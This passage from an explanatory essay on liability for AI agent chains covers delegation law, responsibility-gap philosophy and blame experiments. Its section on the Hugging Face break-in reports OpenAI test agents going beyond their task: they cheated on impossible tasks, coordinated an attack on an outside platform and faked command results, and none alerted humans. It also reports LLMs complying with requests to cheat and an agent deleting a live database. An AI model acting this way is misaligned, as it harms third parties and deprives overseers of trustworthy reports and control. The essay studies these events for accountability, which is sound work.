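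Both theories depend on a duty that the state describes very broadly. It argues that an AI company, like any other business, must develop its products safely, transparently and lawfully, and that the public should not have to pay for protection from its experiments. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That choice was OpenAI's own, so if the court accepts this argument, it will not have to decide what the agents intended or whether their decisions were really theirs.

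Bonta agreed with the legislators behind AB 316. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference, as quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). But the complaint is not based on AB 316, because that law removes a defence and does not give anyone a right to sue.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has cooperated and alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI if it shows that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. It could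 also help Bonta, because a company that knows this has more reason to keep its tests away from the internet.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were a single violation by both defendants, they would owe $400,000 together. If each of the roughly 17,600 steps in the Hugging Face attack counted, they would owe $88 million. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own lawsuit to recover its losses. Barmann reports that Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Florida also argues in that complaint that OpenAI's assurances about the chatbot's reliability were false, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public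 safety risks*.

The table leaves out the bills before Congress and treats the EU Directive as already applying.

| Rule | User | Deployer | Developer | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in California, with AB 316 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lack of reasonable care, causation and a loss that courts compensate |
| EU product liability | Not normally | Yes, if it sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it | Yes, if it supplies the software commercially | A defect, a covered loss and a causal link, with help from presumptions |
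| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Only with intent | Only with intent | Only with intent | Usually intentional access without authorisation |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Unlikely for a private individual | Possibly | Yes, if the case against OpenAI succeeds | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice, or interference with a public right |

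## What happens when software delegates to other software?

The traveller's planning software may pass the shopping to a purchasing program, which may use another program to pay. Srinivasan notes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2026) that different companies often build the programs in such a chain. The first program picks the others while it works, so no human chooses the combination. If something goes wrong, the traveller may not know which companies were involved.

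### Agents who appoint agents

Human agents also delegate work, but people often choose an agent for her own skill or honesty, so the law limits when she can pass the work on. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. Her principal need not grant this authority expressly. For example, someone who asks a London estate agent to sell a house in Spain probably expects her to use a local agent.

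The subagent then has two principals, the agent who appointed him and the original principal. If their instructions conflict, the original principal's take priority. What the subagent does within his authority binds the original principal as if the first agent had done it herself, and she is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The owner of the Spanish house can therefore complain to the agent in London and let her pursue the agent in Spain.

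The first agent is liable for less if she only finds a second agent, who then works directly for the principal. Lawyers call the two coagents. If the second agent does a bad job, the first is normally liable only for her own mistakes, such as recommending someone she knew to be dishonest.

Software cannot be an agent or a subagent under the present Restatement, but the companies that run it can. If a travel site agrees to shop for the traveller and uses another company's purchasing software, the site may be her agent and the other company its subagent. If the site's terms of service say that it uses other providers, that is probably enough to authorise the appointment. It is less clear that she has agreed to a provider that the software found seconds before using it. If she ran both programs on her own laptop, they would both be her tools, and there would be no subagent.

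### A budget of $500

Suppose the traveller wants a waterproof camera for her trip. She tells the travel site's planning agent to spend no more than $500 in total and to buy a camera she can return. The planning agent sets aside $40 for a case and hires a purchasing agent run by another company. The purchasing agent finds a camera for $460 and accepts the seller's terms, which rule out returns and include a storage plan at $15 a month for at least a year.

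| Link | What the record says | What happens to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to planning agent | Waterproof camera, $500 in total, returnable | She sets the limits |
| Planning agent to purchasing agent | Waterproof camera, price up to $460 | The price limit narrows, but the other two limits disappear |
| Purchasing agent to seller | Accepts $460, twelve months of storage at $15, no returns | The traveller faces a bill of $640 for a camera she cannot return |

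An agent can give a subagent less authority than the agent has, but not more. The planning agent was therefore free to lower the price limit. But when it dropped the words "in total" and "returnable", the purchasing agent appeared to have wider authority than the traveller had given anyone.

If agency law applies, the seller can hold the traveller to these terms only if she did something to suggest that the purchasing agent could accept them, or if she ratified the deal by knowingly keeping the camera on those terms. Otherwise the seller has a claim against the purchasing company, which implicitly promised that it had authority. If the law instead attributes a system's output to whoever uses it, the seller has an easier case, although a court would first have to decide whether the traveller or the travel site was using the purchasing agent.

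If the traveller is bound by the contract, she should be able to recover her loss from the travel site. The site is responsible to her both for leaving out her conditions and for what its subagent did. The purchasing company can reply to the site that it followed instructions exactly, but the company might still be at fault if a careful buyer would have asked before accepting a year's subscription.

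Authority can also end while software is still acting on it. If the traveller cancels at noon but the planning agent does not pass this on, the purchasing agent may still buy the camera at 12:04. The purchasing company could fairly say that it had not been told of the cancellation.

No single company's log would reveal the original mistake. The site's log shows a purchase within the price limit, the purchasing company's log shows that it followed an instruction, and the seller's log shows that a buyer accepted its terms. Someone has to compare the exact messages to see that two conditions were dropped between the traveller and the purchasing agent. A summary that the planning agent wrote afterwards might leave out the same conditions.

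*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), explains why such mistakes spread so easily. It borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking them over. Current AI systems comply with nearly any request that does not break a fixed safety rule, so each agent in a chain from A to B to C may pass on a misunderstanding that any of them could have questioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and to challenge it or ask a human to check. The purchasing agent could have asked whether the $460 included the storage plan. But if five agents in a chain all asked questions, answering them could easily take the traveller longer than buying the camera herself.

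### When people and software decide together

In the camera example, a good record shows what each agent did. Beckers and Teubner believe that no record can show this when people and software work together very closely. They start from the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that an international group of journalists investigated. Software helped the journalists label and select documents from an enormous collection. Beckers and Teubner then imagine that the investigation falsely accused innocent people, even though the software worked as intended and the journalists checked its results diligently.

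Beckers and Teubner would treat the journalists and the software as a single collective, a human-machine association, and attribute the accusation to it. The injured person would have to prove that the collective decision was unlawful and caused her loss, but not which member made the mistake. She could sue whoever was at the centre of the network, which might be the news organisation or the software's producer. Beckers and Teubner's general rule makes the producer the main target. Whoever paid could then recover part of the money from the other members.

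They call this enterprise liability. Each member's share would depend on how much it controlled and gained from the network. The proposal is modeled on market-share liability, under which some American courts have made drug companies pay in proportion to their sales when nobody could tell whose pills had harmed a patient.

Sales are much easier to measure than control. Suppose the false accusation costs $1 million, and a court decides that the news organisation received 70% of the benefit and had 40% of the control, and that the producer had the rest. If benefit and control count equally, the news organisation pays $550,000. If control counts twice as much as benefit, it pays $500,000. Beckers and Teubner do not say how to weigh benefit against control, or how a court would work out the percentages.

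Before any of this, a court would have to decide that it cannot separate the contributions of the people and the software. Companies that might have to pay would hold most of the evidence. The producer would want detailed logs if they were likely to show that a journalist had made the mistake. A news organisation might prefer no logs, since it would then share the damages with the producer instead of paying for its employee's error alone. A court could remove the incentive to avoid keeping logs by holding missing records against whoever should have kept them, as Yao suggests.

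The Panama Papers example also doesn't show that the contributions are inseparable. Suppose the software merged the files of two people called J. Martin, and a reporter checked the name but had no date of birth to compare. We would know exactly what each had contributed, but the injured J. Martin could not point to anyone who was careless. Enterprise liability would therefore make the members pay for a joint mistake without proof that anyone was at fault. That may be fair because they chose to work this way and benefited from it, but this reason doesn't depend on being unable to tell who did what.

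Existing law may also do more for him than Beckers and Teubner suggest. Under English libel law, for example, a newspaper can be liable for a false accusation even if it took care, though it may have a defence if publication was in the public interest. A claimant can sue the newspaper without identifying which reporter or program made the mistake.

### When algorithms set each other off

The third category in Beckers and Teubner's scheme has no identifiable actor, either individual or collective. Many algorithms interact and together cause a disaster, though each may work correctly. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within minutes.

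The official account is a joint report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It begins with a large investor using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

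Beckers and Teubner emphasise a different trigger, spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders' programs. They accept that spoofing set off the crash, but think that similarly programmed algorithms caused most of the damage by reinforcing each other. Prosecutors accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of the spoofing. The regulators' report predates the charges against him and does not mention him.

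Each account includes a human decision that a court could judge, Sarao's false orders in one and the investor's choice of a program with no price limit in the other. But it would be hard to make Sarao or the investor pay for everything that followed. The selling program might have done little harm in a calmer market, and no high-frequency trader could have stopped the others.

Beckers and Teubner propose a fund to compensate victims in such cases. Firms that make and use trading algorithms would pay into it through a small market access fee based on their market share. A financial regulator would run the fund and could order firms to make the market safer, for instance by slowing their algorithms down. In extreme cases it could have a dangerous system shut down. They take as their model the American Superfund, which was set up to deal with polluted land, because it covers cleanup as well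 as compensation.

Victims could claim only if the interconnected algorithms had broken a legal duty or a market rule. This condition is hard to reconcile with the fund's purpose, because if each algorithm individually followed the rules, it is not clear who broke one. The regulator might have to write rules for the market as a whole, such as a limit on how far prices may fall in a minute, and hold everyone trading there responsible for a breach.

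A fund can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a firm with 5% of the market could prevent $10 million of harm a year by spending $1 million on testing. If the fund pays for all the harm and charges firms by market share, the testing saves this firm only $500,000 in contributions, so it will not spend the $1 million.

The regulator could correct this by ordering the firm to do the tests, but it would need to know which tests were worthwhile. It could also charge riskier firms more, as an insurer would. Beckers and Teubner would make some firms contribute after a disaster according to their "problem-solving capacity", which assigns the work to firms that can do it but might discourage firms from becoming capable. The Superfund law is a better model, because it also makes polluters pay when the authorities can find them. A fund for algorithms could compensate victims at once and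 then recover the money from any firm that had been careless.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that stores AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents came to work together. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

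OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the test. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them used a system for installing software to leave a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

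Agents delegated a lot of work to each other. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

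They also developed conventions for claiming a job, objecting to a plan or telling others to stop. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. A few volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test but might give the rest useful information. Their cooperation was far from perfect and sometimes ended in conflict.

METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most had several.

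| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring system or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

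The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but the main motive fits the rest of the evidence. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They did not trust it because they thought the scoring system would examine how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, so the cheat would have worked and the agents had no need to attack anyone.

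Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. When one agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

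These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR also had to rely heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

### Which category fits?

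The agents only partly resemble the swarm in Beckers and Teubner's third category. They met by accident, had similar programming and encouraged each other. But Beckers and Teubner turn to a fund because nobody can identify a responsible algorithm, whereas METR could trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it. The agents had also organised themselves far more than traders' programs that merely react to the same prices.

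A human-machine association is a worse fit, since no humans took part in the agents' discussions. That leaves digital assistance, with OpenAI as the principal. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and many of the agents were carrying out one another's assignments. But OpenAI had given all of them their original tasks, so it doesn't matter much which of the 700 agents did what. OpenAI was also easy to identify, since it announced in July that its models were responsible, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

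If the attack was foreseeable, as California argues in its lawsuit, Beckers and Teubner's rule for digital assistance would not apply, and OpenAI should instead be liable for its own carelessness. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the attack. This may reassure customers, but it raises the question of why similar safeguards did not stop the test. METR reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking. That makes sense in a test of hacking skills only if something else keeps the agents contained.

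The case would be much harder if the 700 agents had belonged to fifty companies. Suppose one company's agent had told another company's agent to steal a password. The law of subagents would not help, because neither company had authorised its agent to hire the other's. A court could hold both companies liable if it treated one as having encouraged the theft and the other as having carried it out, but it would need to know whose agent had sent the instruction.

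### How to trace responsibility through a chain

Srinivasan wants the law to require a record whenever one agent hands a task to another. The record would list the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Every agent would also need an identity that others could verify, since a record is useless if nobody knows whose agent it describes. Much of the technology already exists, including standard formats for logging what agents do, but no law requires companies to use it across a whole chain of delegation.

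Such a record would solve the mystery of the $640 camera. At Hugging Face, however, some agents tried to falsify their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. The examples were small, obvious tests, but they show that companies should store these records where the agents cannot alter them. Reading the records is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. A traveller who has lost $140 cannot afford that, so she needs a short record of each handoff rather than thousands of pages of reasoning.

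Someone also has to use the record to judge the people involved. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose an Operational Agency Graph, a diagram of how users, deployers, developers and the software itself influenced each step. A court would look at the goals each program pursued, what the program could predict and what safety features it had. Mukherjee and Chang treat these as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind the software, without making the software a legal person.

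They imagine a user who asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. A court might see on the graph that CreatorBot's developer let it create other agents without any check on what they copied, which would be good evidence of carelessness. The program's goals are much weaker evidence of what a human intended, because CreatorBot may have adopted the goal of copying everything without anyone intending it. The graph cannot replace missing records. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a mathematical way to distribute errors among the agents in a chain, but a court would still have to decide which people or companies should pay for them.

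Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, instead consider whether the principal was careless. A user who picks an obviously unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. They think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely once that agent starts choosing other agents. A duty to supervise makes sense for a company that can inspect the chain and restrict which agents its software may hire. It is too much to expect of the traveller, who may not know that the purchasing agent exists. The travel site is in a much better position to supervise that agent.

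### Who pays when the chain includes several companies?

Srinivasan objects that California's AB 316 does not specify which company may no longer blame the AI when several companies' agents interact. But the law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it seems to prevent all of them from doing so. It leaves open how they should divide the damages.

Srinivasan suggests three rules, which can lead to very different results. Suppose a chain of agents causes $90,000 of harm to an outsider, and a court finds the planning agent's developer 50% at fault, the purchasing company 30% and a payment company 20%, but the purchasing company has no money.

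| Rule | Outsider receives | Planning developer bears | Payment company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $63,000 | $45,000 | $18,000 |
| Each is liable for the whole, then recovers the others' shares if it can | $90,000 | $72,000 | $18,000 |
| The planning developer is presumed responsible and cannot show otherwise | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

The table assumes that the outsider sues the planning developer if she can choose. If each company pays only its own share, she bears the cost of the purchasing company's insolvency, although she had no say in who joined the chain. The other two rules give the planning developer a reason to check that its software hires only companies that can pay. A presumption of responsibility also encourages the developer to keep good records, because it will need them to show that another company was at fault. The drawback is that a small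 developer might respond by letting its agent work only with a few large companies.

Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law handled a similar problem differently. A slave could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but he was liable for other dealings connected with the fund only up to its value. A modern version could cap the traveller's liability to sellers at her $500 budget. That cap would be easier to defend if sellers could see it before they sold her anything.

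### Checks before the deal

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest a way to make such limits visible, although their own question is whether a platform may refuse to let a user's AI agent operate her account. Under what they call certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets certain requirements and may turn away any other. The requirements include that the user has authorised the agent and can withdraw its authority, and that others can audit what it does. Amazon could then refuse Perplexity's shopping agent if it failed these requirements, but not merely because it is software.

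In a longer chain, a certificate for the planning agent would not cover the purchasing agent it appointed. Each new agent would need its own proof of authority, with limits no wider than those of the agent that appointed it. The seller's system could then reject a sale that exceeded $500 in total or ruled out returns. A seller that makes money from storage plans may not want to check these limits carefully, so the law would have to make a sale that exceeds them unenforceable against the traveller.

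Tomašev and colleagues would put the strictest controls on irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or sending an email. They call for "liability firebreaks" there. One version would require the company behind an agent either to accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or to stop and get new approval from the user. In the camera example, the travel site could let its purchasing agent accept a sale without returns and bear the loss itself if the traveller objected, or it could ask her first. It would probably ask her before buying a $460 camera but not before buying a $10 case.

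## Who is answerable when nobody controlled the decision?

When a travel site covers the loss on a camera its software should never have bought, that settles who pays, but the traveller may still want to know why the software did not follow her conditions and whether this will happen again. Similarly, the fund that Beckers and Teubner propose for market crashes could compensate every investor without any trading firm having to explain or justify what it did. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine makes the decision, there may be nobody who can rightly answer for it.

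### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies what a device does in normal use, and someone who operates it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. The same understanding applies to a candle, even though nobody needs a manual for one. A woman who burns her house down with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

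In both cases, responsibility follows control. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

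One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building instructed the lifts to do this. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. It also could not have removed the error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot realistically give up such machines, so they have to deal with the responsibility gap.

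The second premise depends on how much a person must be able to predict. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the best possible result. Matthias dismisses such figures because they do not rule out an error in a particular case. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as probabilities. We blame a driver for overtaking on a blind bend because a car might be coming, even though she cannot tell whether one is.

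The argument also fits his lifts better than it fits many current AI agents. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model does not retrain on each user's requests. Its behaviour still depends on web pages and messages that nobody saw during testing. The developer therefore cannot predict individual decisions but can measure how often the agent oversteps its instructions.

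### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

Many critics reply that somebody chose to use the machine. A drunk driver may have no control over her car when she hits a wall, but she had control when she ordered the drinks and kept her keys. Heyneman could not have foreseen the Davos sponsorship, but he chose to let his agent negotiate without a spending limit. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this a different point.

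He is partly right. Whoever made the earlier choice is responsible for taking a risk, and how much blame she deserves depends on how unreasonable the risk was. A traveller who picked well-tested software, capped its spending and read every confirmation has done nothing wrong, even if the software books her companion into a hotel in the wrong city. If the developer was careful too, then on this reply nobody is to blame.

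The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept that result but deny that it is a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that a gap would exist only if blame were appropriate and nobody could rightly receive it. When blame is appropriate, they think it belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about a control gap, which arises when a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep the risk morally acceptable. On this view, the main question about the agent that deleted PocketOS's database is how to make such agents safe enough to use.

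Peter Königs doubts that defenders of the responsibility gap have shown when it arises or why it should worry anyone. Even when nobody can be blamed, a legislature can give people a reason to take care by imposing strict liability, which makes them pay for harm without any finding of blame. This is a reply to defenders who might argue that the gap will make people less careful.

Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks the practice of holding someone responsible can adapt to new technology. When people cannot fairly resent anyone for a decision, they can still question those involved, demand changes and have the machine corrected.

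Matthias's own definition of responsibility supports Tigard here. He writes that a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and praise. His first premise is convincing for resentment but much less convincing for explanation. A minister's job may require her to explain the failure of a computer system she has never seen.

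A company can give an employee a similar job before it switches an agent on. After the agent has acted, she can report its instructions, its access, the tests it had passed and what the company has changed since. She may not be able to explain why the agent acted as it did, but she can defend the decision to use it or admit fault for that decision. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, yet METR's investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did. California is now asking OpenAI to justify the conditions under which it ran the test.

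### Meaningful human control

An employee can answer for an agent only if she knows enough about it and the people in charge had some influence over what it did. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and recognise her own responsibility for its effects. A system can meet both conditions without a human approving every step.

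The PocketOS agent failed the first condition. The company had good reason to keep its customers' bookings, but the agent's behaviour did not reflect that reason. The second condition is harder to judge. One person may have known that the agent could read the file containing the token, and another may have known that the token could delete live data, but perhaps nobody knew both.

Applying the tracking condition also means deciding whose reasons matter. Shopping software that favours its deployer's partners responds well to the deployer's reasons, but the user would hardly call this meaningful control. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the condition has to give priority to that person's reasons, within the limits of law and safety.

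A company could pretend to meet the tracing condition by naming a supervisor who has neither the time nor the authority to change anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the company and its technology escape most of it.

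Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but they did charge the car's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a car mostly drove itself.

John Danaher describes a different problem, the retribution gap. He believes that people who see harm naturally look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and that there may be no suitable one when a robot causes the harm. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, mention that after Herzberg's death some people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with the crash. Kraaijeveld, another philosopher they cite, replies that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone, and that people should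 learn to control it.

Some experiments suggest that a human working with a machine attracts extra blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judging cases with morally bad outcomes held a human more responsible if her teammate was an AI than if it was another human. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants saw people who acted selfishly as more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them any differently.

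People can blame a powerless person even when no machine is involved. Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave an intermediary a choice between only two outcomes, both unfair. Participants punished the intermediary more in this case than when the person in charge chose an unfair outcome directly.

### Does delegating shift the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. Students in Zurich played in groups of four that split 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also let B choose. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

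This version had 144 participants. In another version, with 132 participants, A could delegate to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it, but could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, but could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
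| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by about 70%, and delegating to the die reduced it by about a third. Players in A's position seem to have anticipated this, since 56% of them delegated to B when the others could punish, compared with only 17% when they could not. In groups that played ten rounds, the punishers did not learn to see through the tactic, and delegation became more common in the later rounds.

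Software, like the die, is not something people can sensibly punish, so its user might expect to keep most of the blame. But software also compares alternatives, as B did, and people may treat its choice as a decision in its own right.

Feier and colleagues compared human and machine delegates in a 2019 experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then decided whether another person's pay should depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

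| Average reward after a wrong answer | Decision-maker used her own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | 7.29 units | 8.26 units |
| Machine delegate | 8.53 units | 12.96 units |

The small difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.559). The difference in the second row is less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

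This evidence is rather weak. The average decision-maker received a reward even after a failure, so less punishment here means a larger reward, by about 44 cents. Feier and colleagues report no direct test of whether a machine delegate helped more than a human one. A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. Participants also did not clearly exploit the advantage. They delegated to the machine in 56% of cases and to a human in 46%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

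The two experiments seem to disagree about whether human delegates protect the person who delegates, since they protected A in Zurich but gave little protection in Germany. This may be because B deliberately chose an unfair split and could be punished for it, while the German delegates only got a puzzle wrong, and only the person who had delegated could lose money. An AI agent that picks a poor hotel is more like the German delegates. One that breaks into a computer to achieve its user's goal is more like B, although it can't be punished by losing points.

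*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that second kind of case. Either a human or an AI asked the other to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants assigned more blame to the one that did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI. Someone who gives an agent a broad aim may therefore escape much of the blame for the method it chooses, at least in other people's eyes.

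Those people may still want a human or a company to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

### Do people behave worse when they delegate to machines?

If delegation makes it easier to avoid blame, people may ask software to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports paid 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

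The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four ways of reporting the rolls.

| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for what the machine should report after each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, let people report for themselves if they preferred. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

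Köbis and colleagues think vague methods make cheating easier because people can ask for profit without asking for a lie. That is plausible, but the dial's design may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. The drop from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, is harder to explain this way because participants who wrote rules had to spell out each false report.

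The results were different in a third study, in which 390 participants wrote instructions for a human and for a machine in ordinary language, the way people usually instruct AI agents. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more.

The agents' behavior differed much more than the requests did. When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. The human agents, 975 other participants, earned more if they followed their instructions, but many reported the rolls honestly.

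A fourth study replaced the die with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, requesting that they declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Machines carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

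The agents' compliance can therefore increase cheating even if principals behave no worse than before. In the die game, 55 of the 390 principals asked a machine to cheat fully. If machines obey 95% of such requests, they would carry out about 52, while human agents who obey 40% would carry out 22.

These four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also reduced compliance by adding a warning to the instructions. An explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's message worked best, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect. But to ban a particular lie, someone has to think of it in advance, whereas many of the human agents refused without any warning.

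Delegating to software does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated, in a game where everyone may lose unless the group contributes enough. One possible reason is that people who must choose a strategy in advance cannot give up on the group halfway through. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human.

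Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let principals claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions, which would also make it easier to hold principals to account. A user who turned a dial towards profit can say that the software misunderstood her, but she could hardly say so if she had told it to report a six whenever the die showed a two.

### People who never delegated anything

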